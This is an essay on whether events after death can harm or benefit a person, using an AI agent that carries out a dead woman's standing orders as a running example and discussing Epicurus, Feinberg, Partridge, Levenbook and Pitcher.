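# Whether the dead have interests that AI agents could still serve

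## What it means to act for someone who has died

Posthumous harm and benefit are harm and benefit to a person from events after that person's death. Aristotle touched on whether they exist, but Heathwood (2026) suggests in *Posthumous Harm* that the first extended discussion in Western philosophy may be a 1974 paper by the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Heathwood's impression is that most people are inclined to deny that events after a person's death can harm or benefit that person. Yet the same people write wills and extract deathbed promises, and someone who keeps such a promise may well feel that it is for the sake of the person who died.

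A principal is the person on whose behalf someone acts, and an agent is whoever or whatever acts for them, such as an executor, a friend or, more recently, an AI system. Suppose a woman leaves an AI agent some money and three standing orders: keep her letters private, finish her catalogue of local birds, and send her grandson a message every year on his birthday. After she dies, a neighbour reports a pair of redstarts nesting behind the church, and the agent checks the report and adds an entry to the catalogue. What, if anything, does that entry do for her?

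Products of late 2026 could do most of what the story describes. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes OpenAI's Dots as always-on agents, each with its own cloud computer and browser, that keep working while the user is away. Such products are still designed for users who will come back. Gemini Spark, for example, is designed to ask before it spends money or sends emails, according to Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026), and a dead woman cannot answer. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) sketches an agent that would need no answer and would carry out its principal's will indefinitely.

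### Four questions about one act

To ask what the redstart entry does for the woman is to run four questions together:

1. Does the act follow her instruction?
2. Does it fulfil something she wanted?
3. Is it good for her?
4. Would leaving it undone wrong her?

The answer to each question may be yes for the redstarts, so the questions are easy to confuse. If the story changed slightly, the questions would have different answers.

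An instruction is what the principal told the agent to do, and following it can fail to achieve what the principal wanted. The woman told the agent to send her grandson birthday messages. She wanted him to feel remembered, but that wish was her reason for the instruction, not part of it. Suppose that at nineteen he finds the messages upsetting and asks the agent to stop. Sending the next one would follow her instruction but work against her wish.

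What she wanted may be bad for her. Suppose a local historian claims in print that she cheated her sister out of a house, and that the letters would clear her. She wanted them kept private and made no exceptions. An agent that keeps them locked away follows her instruction and gives her what she wanted, but if a good name is one of the things that make a life go well, keeping them private also harms her in one respect. Living people often want things that are bad for them too, and a friend who goes along with it does not always help them.

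Wronging someone means violating what one owes them, and it may be possible without harming them. Suppose nothing can be good or bad for the woman any more. The company that runs the agent took her money and promised to see her orders carried out. If it keeps the money and deletes the catalogue, it still seems to have wronged her, by breaking a promise or misusing her property. The wrongdoer is probably the company rather than the agent, since it is far from clear that software can owe anybody anything. Now suppose she had also secretly hoped that someone would put up a nest box for the swifts. A stranger who put one up would fulfil her wish and perhaps do her some good, but nobody would wrong her by not doing so, because nobody owes it to her.

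Some people will deny that a person can be wronged without being harmed. The most familiar way to wrong a person is to harm that person wrongfully, and Heathwood notes that some moral theories recognise no other. On such a theory, we cannot say whether the company wronged the woman without first saying whether it made things worse for her. Heathwood also lists acts whose moral standing depends at least partly on whether the dead can gain or lose. Two of them, revealing secrets about the dead and helping to complete their unfinished projects, could have come from the woman's orders. Much of the moral assessment of her case therefore depends on what it is for something to be good for her.

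### What "good for her" means

The redstart entry is good for birdwatchers, and a birthday message may be good for the grandson, but that doesn't make either one good for *her*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates the difference with a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. A gift to charity may likewise be morally good and good for its recipients, but whether it benefits the giver is still an open question. Philosophers use "well-being" for how well a person's life goes for that person, and posthumous benefit, if it exists, is a benefit to well-being in this sense.

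A person has an interest in something when the person gains or loses by how it turns out. The most widely accepted way to make this exact, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) explains, is to compare two lives. Take an event E. Add up everything that is good in itself in the person's whole life as it actually goes, subtract everything that is bad in itself, and call the result L(with E). Then imagine a world as much like the actual one as possible except that E does not happen, and do the same sum for the life the person has there: L(without E). The value of E for the person is

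L(with E) − L(without E).

An event was in a person's interests, and benefited them overall, if their life with it is better than their life would have been without it. If their life is worse with it, the event was a harm. The encyclopedia's example is a cup of coffee. With made-up numbers, if the drinker's life comes to 100 with the coffee and 90 without it, the coffee was worth 10 to them. Only things that are good or bad in themselves go into these totals, so a headache would count but the aspirin that prevents it doesn't.

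This comparison is between two whole lives, not between a person's condition before and after the event. Some philosophers define harm by before and after. For Walter Glannon, to suffer harm is to end up worse off than one was. That definition may rule out posthumous harm, because someone who no longer exists may have no level of well-being to sink to, not even zero. Fred Feldman suspected that the ordinary concept of harm includes some such condition, and he was careful to claim only that an event after death might be *bad for* a person. Heathwood advises against getting too attached to the word, which seems right. If the deletion of the catalogue makes the woman's life worse than it would otherwise have been, it hardly matters whether that counts as "harm" in ordinary English. From here on, "harm" and "benefit" refer to the comparison between whole lives.

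Comparing whole lives also makes the claim that the dead have interests somewhat less strange. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, whatever is in a person's interests is timelessly so. The claim is then that the woman's life as a whole is better or worse because of what happens this April, which doesn't require a corpse to have something at stake in April. That is at least not obvious nonsense, though it leaves open when she gains or loses, which turns out to be an awkward question.

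The discussion assumes throughout that there is no afterlife and that the woman stops existing when she dies. If she were watching from heaven, the agent could please or distress her in the ordinary way, and there would be no special puzzle. The second assumption is stronger than saying that her experiences stop, since some philosophers, including Feldman, think that people go on existing for a while as corpses. Heathwood sets that view aside partly for simplicity, and points out that the same problem would still arise for anyone whose death was violent enough to leave no corpse.

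### Three theories of well-being

The subtraction gives no hint of what belongs in the sum. Philosophers usually sort the candidates into three theories.

Hedonism is the theory that only pleasant and painful experiences are good or bad for a person in themselves. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, how good or bad an experience is depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. On ordinary versions of hedonism, the agent's work does nothing for the woman. She may have felt real relief on the day she gave her orders, and a hedonist can count that as a benefit, but she would have felt the same relief if the agent had broken down the morning after the funeral. Her pleasures and pains are the same in both lives, so the subtraction comes to zero for every entry and every message. In an unusual variant devised by Feldman, the worth of a pleasure depends partly on whether the thing enjoyed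 is true, so the value of her relief could depend on whether the letters stay private.

According to the desire-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes better when what they want happens, whether or not they know it. Part of the theory's appeal comes from Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary tank in which someone could seem to be writing a great novel. Most people who want to write a novel want to actually write one, so the machine would leave their desire unsatisfied, however pleasant the experience. A desire counts as satisfied when the thing desired happens, whatever the person feels. A desire for the rain to stop, for example, is satisfied if the rain stops. The plain version of the theory doesn't require the person to be alive when that happens. Heathwood illustrates this with a man called Zed, who wants to be cremated but is buried. On the plain version, the burial is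 bad for Zed. By the same reasoning, if the woman wanted her catalogue finished, finishing it is good for her, and how good depends on how strongly she wanted it. But few philosophers accept the plain version. Defenders of the theory often restrict which desires count, and a few do so specifically to exclude desires about what happens after death.

An objective-list theory holds that some things are good for a person whether or not the person wants them. Knowledge, friendship and achievement are common entries, and whether the dead can gain anything depends on what is on the list. Heathwood imagines that the actor Christopher Walken dies believing Quentin Tarantino will win an Oscar the following year, and Tarantino doesn't win. If false belief is on the list of bad things, an event after Walken's death settled that his life had one more bad thing in it. For the woman, achievement seems the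 more promising entry, but if the agent writes the last third of the catalogue, it isn't clear that the finished book is *her* achievement. Peter Railton raised a more general objection to such lists, arguing that what is good for a person must have some connection with what that person would find attractive, at least if rational and aware. It is hard to see that connection in a benefit that never appealed to the woman during her life and arrives when she can no longer come to value it.

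Hedonism, then, rules out posthumous benefit, and the other two theories can allow it. Philosophers have reached no consensus on which theory is true, so we can't simply apply the true one to the dead. Many of them think the experience machine refutes hedonism, but hedonism is more defensible than its reputation suggests, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being calls it methodologically unsound to dismiss the theory after only a brief discussion of that thought experiment. Heathwood sees a further difficulty, which is that some philosophers hold or amend a theory of well-being partly because of what it implies about the dead. Ben Bramble, for example, argues for hedonism on the ground that it rules out posthumous harm. If that is a fair way to argue, nobody can establish which theory is true before considering whether the dead can be benefited or harmed. Judgments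 about cases like the woman's are part of the evidence for a theory, which is one reason so much of the debate proceeds by thought experiment.

### Whether death is bad is a separate question

Whether events after a person's death can be good or bad for them is easily confused with the more famous question of whether death itself is bad for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on death gives the example of Hilda, who dies at 25 with a lifetime total, in pleasure minus pain, of 250. Had she lived, she would have had 25 more good years, worth another 250, and then five bad ones worth −50, for a total of 450. Her death therefore left her total 200 lower. A hedonist can accept all these figures and consistently hold that Hilda's death was a terrible misfortune for her, but that nothing done afterward, such as what someone does with her letters, is good or bad for her.

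If the woman with the birds died at ninety, with only months of pain ahead of her, her death may not have been a misfortune. On the desire-satisfaction theory, the loss of the catalogue could still be a misfortune for her.

People can deny this without accepting hedonism. Some opponents rely on the experience requirement, the claim that an event can be good or bad for a person only if it affects that person's experience. Others rely on the existence requirement, the claim that something can be bad in itself for a person at a time only if the person exists at that time. The existence requirement is harder to dismiss, because it has force even for someone who thinks people can be harmed by things they never find out about. It descends from an argument Epicurus made against the fear of death.

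## Epicurus on death, and what follows for events after it

Epicurus (341–270 BC), who taught in Athens, held that pleasure is the aim of life. By pleasure he chiefly meant freedom from pain and anxiety, so he regarded the fear of death as a practical problem as well as a mistake. He argued against it in a few lines of a letter to a follower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his argument perhaps the most influential case against the view that death can harm the person who dies.

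In the *Letter to Menoeceus*, Epicurus tells his reader to get used to the belief that death is no concern of ours, because "all good and evil lie in sensation and sensation ends with death." A few sentences later he seems to make the same point again, saying that death is not present while we exist, and that once it is present, we no longer exist. He concludes that death is nothing to either the living or the dead.

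"Death" here has to mean being dead. Dying can be excruciating, and a dying person is still alive to feel it.

### The two arguments in the letter

The remark about sensation and the remark about existence are different arguments, and someone could accept one and reject the other. The argument from experience goes like this:

1. Something can be good or bad for a person only if it affects that person's experience. (This is the experience requirement.)
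2. The dead experience nothing.
3. So being dead is neither good nor bad for the person who is dead.

Epicurus's argument doesn't depend on hedonism, although he was a hedonist and "lie in sensation" sounds like hedonism. In Robert Drew Hicks's translation, Epicurus writes only that good and evil "imply awareness". Someone could agree with that and still think that friendship is good in itself, provided it makes some difference to what the friends experience. The requirement also has some appeal outside Epicurus's school. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, whom Heathwood quotes, asked how anything could really benefit a person without touching or altering that person.

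The argument from existence doesn't mention experience:

1. Something can be bad in itself for a person at a time only if the person exists at that time. (This is the existence requirement.)
2. While the person exists, death has not come and cannot yet be bad for them.
3. Once death has come, the person does not exist.
4. So there is no time at which death is bad in itself for the person.

### From death to later events

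Both of Epicurus's arguments about death also apply to events after it. The argument from experience needs one new premise, that events after a person's death do not affect anything the person ever experiences. That is hard to deny if there is no afterlife. So if the experience requirement is true, the redstart entry is neither good nor bad for the woman.

The argument from existence takes more steps, because an event can be bad for someone through what it leads to:

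1. Whatever is bad in itself for a person is bad for that person at some time.
2. Something can be bad in itself for a person at a time only if the person exists at that time.
3. People stop existing when they die.
4. So nothing is bad in itself for a person at any time after death.
5. An event after death cannot make anything bad in itself for the person at an earlier time, while the person was alive.
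6. So an event after death is not bad in itself for the person, and it leads to nothing that is.

If "good" replaces "bad", the same steps rule out posthumous benefit. Premise 5 corresponds to Epicurus's remark that death is not present to the living. Opponents have denied each of the doubtful premises. Thomas Nagel thought a misfortune need not have a date, and Harriet Baber rejects the existence requirement. George Pitcher's reply, which became the standard one, places the harm within the person's lifetime.

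### The missing subject

The idea that things can go well or badly for the dead was already old when Epicurus attacked it. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle discusses Solon's advice to wait for the end of a life before calling it happy. He notes that even the end may not settle the matter, because people think a dead man can still fare well or badly through honours, dishonours and the fortunes of his children and later descendants, as a living man can through events he never hears of. Aristotle is reporting an opinion, and he sees a difficulty with it. A family's luck may rise and fall for generations, and it would be odd if the dead man became happy and wretched by turns. But he thinks it would also be odd if his descendants' fortunes had no effect on him at all, and he settles for a weak effect.

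Aristotle's comparison with the unaware living person suggests that if living people can gain or lose by things they never find out about, then not finding out doesn't prevent gain or loss, and the dead can gain or lose too. Heathwood considers this the most important argument for posthumous harm. Its premise about the living depends on cases such as Feinberg's man who is slandered without knowing it. If these cases succeed, the experience requirement is false, and the argument from experience fails for both death and later events.

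The possibility of unfelt harm does not answer the argument from existence. Suppose the woman falls into a coma on Sunday and dies on Tuesday without waking. If someone burns her catalogue on Monday, anyone who believes in unfelt harms can say that the fire was bad for the woman in the hospital bed. If the fire happens on Wednesday instead, she is equally unaware of it, but there is no longer a living person for it to be bad for. Philosophers call this the problem of the missing subject, because harm seems to need someone who suffers it, and after a death that person is gone. Ernest Partridge and Joan Callahan are among the philosophers who have rejected posthumous harm for this reason.

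The two fires also provide some evidence against Epicurus, though probably not much. Since she would have felt neither fire, it is hard to believe that burning a life's work is a misfortune for its author on Monday but not on Wednesday. But some of our dismay may be about the catalogue, which is destroyed just as thoroughly on either day, rather than about her.

The existence requirement has to be limited to what is bad in itself for a person, because an event can harm someone who doesn't exist yet when it takes place. Heathwood imagines a company that dumps toxic waste near the house where a boy called Jules will be born two years later. The dumping may well harm Jules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case, in which someone sets a bomb that goes off 150 years later and kills people who had not been born when it was set. In neither case is the early event bad in itself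 for the victims. The dumping is bad for Jules because of something it leads to, say an illness. The requirement applies to the illness rather than the dumping, and Jules exists when he is ill.

With that restriction the requirement is much more plausible, but it does little to show that the dead can be harmed. Waste can harm someone who doesn't exist yet because its effects occur later, when he does exist. An event after someone's death would have to work backward in time, harming a person who existed only before it.

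The restricted version seems undeniable for pain, since there can't be a headache that nobody has. But pain is the easiest case for Epicurus. If a ruined reputation or a failed project is bad in itself, it is less clear that it can be bad for someone only while that person exists. The existence requirement sounds like a truism partly because pain is the first example to come to mind, and a defender of posthumous harm can fairly ask for an argument that covers the other cases.

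### Why death can be bad when later events are not

A hedonist can count Hilda's death at 25 as a misfortune for her without counting anything done afterward as one. Someone who rejects hedonism but accepts either of Epicurus's two requirements can do the same.

The usual answer to Epicurus is that death is bad because of what it takes away, even if being dead is painless. This answer is consistent with the experience requirement. As Heathwood understands it, an event affects someone's experience if the experience would have been different without the event. Hilda would have had thirty more years of experience if she had not died, so her death meets the requirement. Burning her letters a week after the funeral does not, because her experience would have been the same without it.

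The existence requirement likewise allows that Hilda's death was bad for her, but not that the burning of her letters was. If she had not died at 25, she would have existed during the years she lost, so there would have been someone for those years to be good for. But she would be dead whether or not the letters burned, so their survival could not be good for her.

On this account, death is bad for Hilda because her life as a whole contains less good than it would have contained otherwise, not because death is bad in itself. The existence requirement doesn't apply to that comparison. It is therefore consistent to accept that death is bad for her, although there may be no date on which she is worse off, and still demand a date for the harm of burning her letters.

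Epicurus could reply that an event is bad for someone only if it adds something bad to their life, not if it merely keeps something good out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with the example of a painless coma that deprives someone of a week of good life, which seems plainly bad for the person. This is a strong objection, and it leaves his reasoning weaker against the fear of death, which he designed it to address, than against worries about what happens after death.

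### What Epicurus asked his own executors to do

Epicurus taught that nothing after his death could matter to him, but he left a will, which the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius preserved in *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 edition). His two heirs, Amynomachus and Timocrates, were to make the garden available to his successor Hermarchus and the other members of the school. He told the school to help preserve its common life there "in perpetuity". He also asked for a yearly celebration of his birthday and a gathering on the twentieth of each month in memory of himself and his friend Metrodorus, and he told the heirs to look after Metrodorus's children. According to a note in the same edition, the school kept up the monthly gathering for centuries.

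Cicero, in *De Finibus*, thought Epicurus's will contradicted his philosophy. He granted that the instructions were those of an amiable man, but asked why someone who believed that nothing concerns us after death should plan his birthday celebrations so carefully.

One defence is that making a will comforts the person who makes it, and comfort is a pleasure that a living person feels. James Warren (2001), in *Epicurus' Dying Wishes*, finds this inadequate. Epicurus could have enjoyed a pleasant thought about the future just by thinking it. Instead he drew up a careful legal document and seems to have deposited a related bequest in the public archive of Athens, which looks like the behaviour of someone who wanted his instructions carried out. Epicurus had also argued that if something causes no distress when it comes, dreading it beforehand is "empty", like the fear of a dental appointment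 that one knows will be painless. Warren argues that looking forward to an event that will bring one no pleasure must be empty in the same way, so the pleasure of anticipating it, though real, has no basis.

A better defence is that Epicurus cared about Metrodorus's children. They would still be alive after his death and could go hungry, so providing for them makes sense whether or not the dead can benefit. Warren says the obstacle to this defence is Epicurus's egoism, not his hedonism. Someone who thinks pleasure is good whoever feels it has an obvious reason to leave money to orphans, but someone who thinks each person should pursue only their own pleasure doesn't, at least when the orphans will receive the money after that person's death. Epicureans gave friendship a large place in a happy life, but whether their theory could allow for real concern for a friend's good is disputed.

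The executors are in an easier position because they are alive. They can't justify carrying out the will by saying that Epicurus would be worse off if they didn't. But Warren suggests that if the will describes what is good for the community, they can carry it out for the community's sake. The will then works more like advice than a command, and a community of perfectly wise Epicureans wouldn't need a will.

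An Epicurean would say much the same about any agent acting for the dead, including the woman's. On Warren's reading, even the relief she felt when she gave her orders was empty. Heathwood notes that if a person must exist to be harmed, she may also have to exist to be wronged, so if the Epicurean relies on the existence requirement, it may be impossible to wrong the woman as well. Her instructions would still be worth reading, because she knew her grandson and her birds. The agent should finish the catalogue if birdwatchers will use it, and send the birthday messages as long as the grandson is glad to get them. When he asks the agent to stop, she has no interest that counts against his request.

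## Feinberg's case of the man slandered without knowing it

Epicurus's argument from experience fails if people can lose something without ever feeling the loss. Feinberg (1977) gives the best-known example in *Harm and Self-Interest*, with himself as the victim. Someone spreads libels about him among hundreds of people in a remote part of the country. They scorn and mock him, but he never finds out. Feinberg thinks the libels still harm him, because he has an interest in a good reputation for its own sake, as well as in avoiding the embarrassment, hurt feelings and lost income that a bad one can bring.

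Feinberg mentions two other examples, a trespasser who takes one unseen step onto someone's land and a husband or wife who has a secret affair, but he doesn't rely on them much. Some people doubt that it is reasonable to mind the trespasser or to treat a spouse's love as a kind of property, but hardly anyone doubts that it is reasonable to mind slander.

Feinberg then imagines the libel happening after his own death. An enemy forges documents that seem to prove he was an adulterer and a plagiarist, and shows them to the public, including his widow, his children and his former colleagues. Feinberg asks why he would have to know about this libel for it to harm him if he didn't have to know about the first.

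### Getting what one wants and being pleased about it

The answer depends on what gives a person an interest in something. Feinberg thinks that, apart from basic needs such as health, people have a stake in things because they want them. But a want creates a stake only when it is deep and lasting, and when its object is something the person can reasonably hope for and help to bring about. Most football fans badly want their team to win, but unless they have bet on the match, a defeat only spoils their mood.

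Feinberg also borrows the philosopher W. D. Ross's distinction between the fulfilment of a want and its satisfaction. A want is fulfilled when the thing wanted comes about. Satisfaction is the contentment people usually feel when they believe that has happened. Either can occur without the other. A woman who finishes a book after ten years may feel only tired, and a man whose friends lie to him about his failing business may be content.

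Feinberg argues that a person's interest is served when what they want happens and harmed when it doesn't, whatever they feel. He says we are pleased because we think we have got what we wanted, so what we wanted can't have been just the pleasure. This looks too strong as a claim about all wants, since plenty of people want a hot bath only for how it feels. It is more convincing about wanting one's children to be safe or one's name to be clean, and his argument depends only on wants like those.

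He also thought most people would agree that the important thing is to get what they want, even if it brings them no joy. The philosopher Derek Parfit persuaded him to add that this is less clear when someone expects that getting what he wants will disappoint him. But Feinberg thought the claim still held when the person could never find out whether he got it, and the dead can never find out.

Death still defeats most of a person's interests. Feinberg wanted to produce an excellent book himself, and an excellent book by somebody else would not have fully satisfied him. But if someone wants a cause to triumph, or wants other people to think well of them, that can still happen or fail to happen after they die. So it matters what the woman with the bird catalogue wanted. If she wanted her village to have a full record of its birds, the redstart entry helps to achieve that. If she wanted to complete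 the record herself, her death made that impossible, whatever the agent writes.

### One ruined institution, three deaths

Feinberg bases his case for posthumous harm on three versions of one story. A man spends thirty years building up an institution, partly for the good he believes it does and partly for his own glory.

- **Case A.** The institution collapses in disgrace a month before he dies. His friends hide the news from him, and he dies contented.
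- **Case B.** The institution is flourishing when he dies. It begins to founder a month later, and within a year it has collapsed and taken his reputation with it.
- **Case C.** Everything happens as in Case B, but conspirators are behind it. They made him solemn promises, and once he is dead they break them out of malice and envy, spreading lies about him and revealing secret plans.

Feinberg thinks few people would deny that the man in Case A suffers a grievous harm. In Case B the same interests are ruined in the same way, and the man is just as unaware of it. Feinberg could find no relevant difference, except that in Case B there may seem to be nobody left to harm. In 1977 he answered that the true subjects of harm are interests, and that an interest can still be harmed after its owner has died.

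Feinberg expected that this would not convince some readers, and for them he relied on Case C. He argued that breaking a promise wrongs somebody, who can only be the person who received the promise. If the man can be wronged in his absence, it should also be possible to harm him in his absence. But Case C seems to add less than Feinberg hoped, since a critic can deny that anyone can wrong the dead, or accept that the man was wronged but deny that he was harmed. The argument therefore depends mostly on the comparison between Cases A and B.

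### From unfelt harm to posthumous harm

Thomas Nagel (1970), in *Death*, describes a man who is betrayed by his friends and despised by people who are polite to his face. Nagel finds it hard to accept the view that what you don't know can't hurt you, which implies that none of this is a misfortune for the man unless he suffers as a result. He argues that the natural explanation for why people are unhappy to discover a betrayal is that it was already bad for them. If betrayal were bad only because discovering it is upsetting, it would be hard to say what the person who discovers it is upset about.

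Nozick's experience machine supports a similar point about good things. Many people judge that a life in the real world is better for the person living it than a life in the machine that feels exactly the same. If they are right, how well a life goes depends on more than experience.

Heathwood sets out the argument that these cases support:

1. An event can be bad for a person even if it has no effect on that person's experience.
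2. If so, then an event after a person's death can be bad for that person.
3. So an event after a person's death can be bad for that person.

Premise 1 denies the experience requirement. Premise 2 is the step from Case A to Case B. Feinberg observed in 1974 that the law rarely treats defamation as an injury to the dead, apparently on the principle that what a dead man doesn't know can't hurt him. Anyone who rejects posthumous harm only for that reason should accept premise 2. Nagel thought the step was small, since for some purposes time is "just another type of distance". But a man whom people mock from a thousand miles away is still alive. As Geoffrey Scarre puts it in *Speaking of the Dead*, the basic problem with the dead is that they lack existence, not awareness.

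Premise 1 needs more care than Feinberg gave it. Kultgen (2022), in *Posthumous Repugnancy*, points out that the slander could affect the victim even if he never knows about it. Someone who heard it might turn him down for a job, and he might have a miserable year without ever learning why. If the slander seems bad for him because of effects like that, we can't use the case to draw conclusions about the dead. The case has to exclude every felt effect, at any time, so Kultgen adds Nagel's condition that the man does not suffer as a result.

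That condition fits poorly with the version of the case in Feinberg's later book *Harm to Others* (1984), which Kultgen quotes. There the libel spreads among a group whose good opinion Feinberg covets and cherishes. This makes his interest more believable, since many people care little what distant strangers think. But his isolation is harder to believe, because people tend to notice when those whose opinion they cherish start treating them differently.

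### Partridge's reply

Ernest Partridge emphasized this difficulty in 1981. Unusually for an opponent, he accepts premise 2. He could find no logical basis for distinguishing a dead man from a living man whom slander never affects, so he thought slander must harm both or neither. He reluctantly concluded that it harms neither.

Partridge agreed with Feinberg that people's interests are normally in things happening, not in feeling pleased about them. But he argued that an event can be in someone's interest only if it matters to someone, and after the person's death it is merely an event. Having a stake in something also means standing to gain or lose by it, and nothing that happens now can change any moment of a life that is over. Partridge thought future generations could have an interest in a clean environment, even though they don't exist yet, because we can still affect the conditions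 in which they will live. He denied that the dead have interests because nothing can affect them, not simply because they don't exist. If the slander case is strict enough, nothing in it affects the living victim either, since his life is the same from beginning to end whether or not anyone tells the lies.

Partridge knew this might seem absurd. He admitted that he found it hard to get rid of a lingering suspicion that the lies do harm the man, and he tried to explain it away.

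Part of Partridge's explanation is that we don't fully believe the slander will never affect its victim. Nobody can be certain that it won't lead to a cold stare or a missing invitation. Partridge thought the harm seemed to fade as the audience became more remote, from professional colleagues in the next state to villagers in Borneo. He took this as a sign that we are responding to the chance that the slander will get back to the victim.

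He also thought that readers confuse their own position with the victim's. Readers know about the slander, so to them something bad has plainly happened that concerns the victim, but from the victim's point of view nothing has happened. They do this more easily when the story is in the first person, as Feinberg's is, because anyone who says "suppose someone libels me" is imagining being the ignorant victim while also knowing about the libel.

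He answered Nagel in a similar way. Morally mature people come to regard betrayal as bad, whoever suffers it. When they find out that someone has betrayed them, they apply that judgment to their own case and become unhappy. On this account, the discovery can hurt them even if the undiscovered betrayal did them no harm.

Partridge suspected that people are reluctant to call a slander harmless because doing so sounds like permission to slander. He still held that slandering the dead is wrong, and argued for this from a social contract among the living.

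### Whether the reply works

The fading that Partridge noticed is weak evidence for his view, because Feinberg's account predicts it too. Most scientists have more of a stake in what their colleagues think of them than in what villagers in Borneo think. To separate the two explanations, we need a victim who cares a great deal but whom no feedback can reach. Case A comes close, because the man has given thirty years to the institution but has only a month to live, and his friends control what he hears. The institution's collapse seems a disaster for him, even if we shorten the month to an hour. If we were responding only to the chance of feedback, it should seem a slight misfortune with a month left, and less of one with an hour left.

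If Heathwood's impression is correct, most people deny that later events can harm the dead, yet many think that Nagel's betrayed man is unfortunate. Partridge's feedback explanation fits this pattern, since feedback can't reach the dead, but so does the existence requirement. The pattern therefore gives no reason to prefer Partridge's view to the view that slander harms the living man but not the dead one.

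The appeal to the victim's point of view has a different problem. Partridge insists that we judge the harm from that viewpoint alone, which comes close to assuming the experience requirement. From the point of view of someone in the experience machine, the novel is going splendidly. If only that viewpoint counts, the machine doesn't harm its user, but the example was meant to test whether only that viewpoint counts. We often judge from outside how well someone's life is going. Nagel mentions a man who wastes his life cheerfully looking for a way to communicate with asparagus plants, and his cheerfulness doesn't seem enough to show that his life is going well.

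Partridge argues more convincingly that a good reputation might be good in itself without being good for the person who has it. The burned catalogue example raised a similar doubt. Successful lies are bad in any case, and it is hard to tell by introspection whether we also think they harm the victim. This weakens the slander case, but it seems to weaken Nagel's example less, because there we feel sorry for the man rather than concerned about loyalty in general.

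Partridge may also have conceded more than he needed to. One of his main objections to posthumous interests is that nobody is left to have them, but the living victim of slander still exists. A critic of Feinberg could accept that slander harms the living man, reject premise 2, and use the existence requirement to separate Case A from Case B. This critic would not have to say that the betrayed man has lost nothing, but would have to accept that the collapse of the institution, a disaster for its founder, would have been no misfortune for him if it had happened a few weeks later, after his death, even though he would have felt the same either way. How bad that consequence is depends on how far one trusts the existence requirement outside cases of pain.

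### Feinberg's change of mind

Feinberg's view of who or what suffers posthumous harm changed more than once. In 1974 he allowed that an interest surviving its owner might be a kind of fiction, though one that most living people have an interest in preserving. In 1977 he dropped that idea and called interests the "true subjects of harms". He withdrew that description in *Harm to Others*, in a passage Heathwood quotes, because it suggested a bizarre picture, "as if each interest were a little person in its own right".

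The 1977 view also had a more practical fault. It held that a person is harmed only derivatively, as the owner of a harmed interest. In Feinberg's example, Cain punches Abel on the nose. The punch directly harms Abel's interest in an undamaged nose, and it harms Abel because the interest is his. This works while Abel is alive, but once he is dead the interest has no owner, so something bad for it need not be bad for him. Scarre similarly points out that a slanderer with a grudge against a dead woman's reputation, but not against the woman, would be very odd. Likewise, an agent that benefited the interests the bird-lover left behind might still do nothing for *her*.

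In 1984 Feinberg therefore went back to treating a person as the victim, this time the ante-mortem person, who was alive and had the interest. Scarre reports that Feinberg used the term "moral estate" for those of a person's interests that later events can still advance or set back.

The contents of that estate depend on what the person cared about. Scarre imagines that after a Professor Jones dies, a jealous colleague falsely accuses him of scientific dishonesty. If Jones wanted the world to remember him as an honest scientist, the slander harms him. If he cared only about the opinion of those closest to him, it harms him only if it reaches them. If he didn't care what anyone would think of him, it may not harm him at all, although Scarre thinks it may still wrong him.

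### Levenbook's defence without desires

Levenbook (2013), in *Welfare and Harm After Death*, argues that people can be harmed after death, without appealing to what they wanted. In an example that Heathwood reports, someone sexually abuses a woman in a coma. The abuse degrades her, and Levenbook holds that degradation is bad in itself for the person degraded, even if she never feels it. Levenbook argues that sexually abusing a corpse also degrades the person whose corpse it is, and so harms someone who has died.

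This pair of examples has the same gap as Cases A and B. The woman in the coma exists, but if people stop existing when they die, the dead person does not. Levenbook tries to close the gap by arguing that a human condition can have "residual boundaries", meaning that someone can count as being in that condition because of events after the person is gone. Suppose, for example, that a living woman acquires a right that others do something after her death. The right already determines which later acts would respect or violate it, and her death does not change that. Someone who accepts the existence requirement may not be persuaded, and is likely to ask how anyone can violate the rights of a person who no longer exists. Levenbook also describes the argument as "not complete", because it establishes only what many people regard as a necessary condition for harm.

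Heathwood also raises Railton's objection to objective lists, that such harms may have no connection with anything the person would have cared about. The objection is weak in the case of the woman in the coma, since almost anyone who learned of such abuse would be horrified by it. It is stronger in the case of the corpse. Some people sincerely say that they don't mind what happens to their remains, and if abuse of the corpse harms one of them, that person would not have minded the harm beforehand. Levenbook could reply that people can be wrong about what degrades them, as someone brought up to expect contempt may not object to it. That seems true, but Feinberg's cases were persuasive largely because the man cared so much, and Levenbook would lose that support by replying this way.

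Explaining posthumous harm without desires also makes it harder to say when the harm occurs. An account based on desires can place the harm at the time when the person had the desire. If degradation is bad even for people who never minded it, there is no obvious date for the harm, and Levenbook deliberately leaves the question open. Kant, by contrast, wrote that someone who repeats an evil falsehood about him a hundred years from now injures him "right now", but Scarre notes that Kant did not explain how that is possible.

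## Pitcher's case of the father who dies before his son

Kant's claim needs an account of how a later event can injure someone who is still alive. George Pitcher offered one in his 1984 paper "The Misfortunes of the Dead", which Hauskeller (2017) retells and criticises in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*. Pitcher's central example is the philosopher and bishop George Berkeley, whose son William died at fourteen.

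Pitcher supposes that Berkeley's son William had a genetic condition that made an early death inevitable. Knowing this would have made Berkeley miserable, but his misfortune was that the son he loved was going to die young, and he had that misfortune whether or not he knew about it. Pitcher then supposes that Berkeley died first, say when William was ten, and so never found out. He argues that Berkeley would still have had this misfortune during his own lifetime. In Pitcher's words, "the shadow of harm that an event casts can reach back" across the person's death.

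### Who suffers the harm

Pitcher says we can describe a dead person either as she was at some stage of her life, which he calls the ante-mortem person, or as she is now that she is dead, which he calls the post-mortem person. The post-mortem person can't be harmed, because "the dead, if they exist at all, are so much dust" (Pitcher, quoted in Franchitti, 2026, *I Owe It To Her*). But when people say that a dead grandmother was a fine swimmer, they mean the ante-mortem person, the woman who swam.

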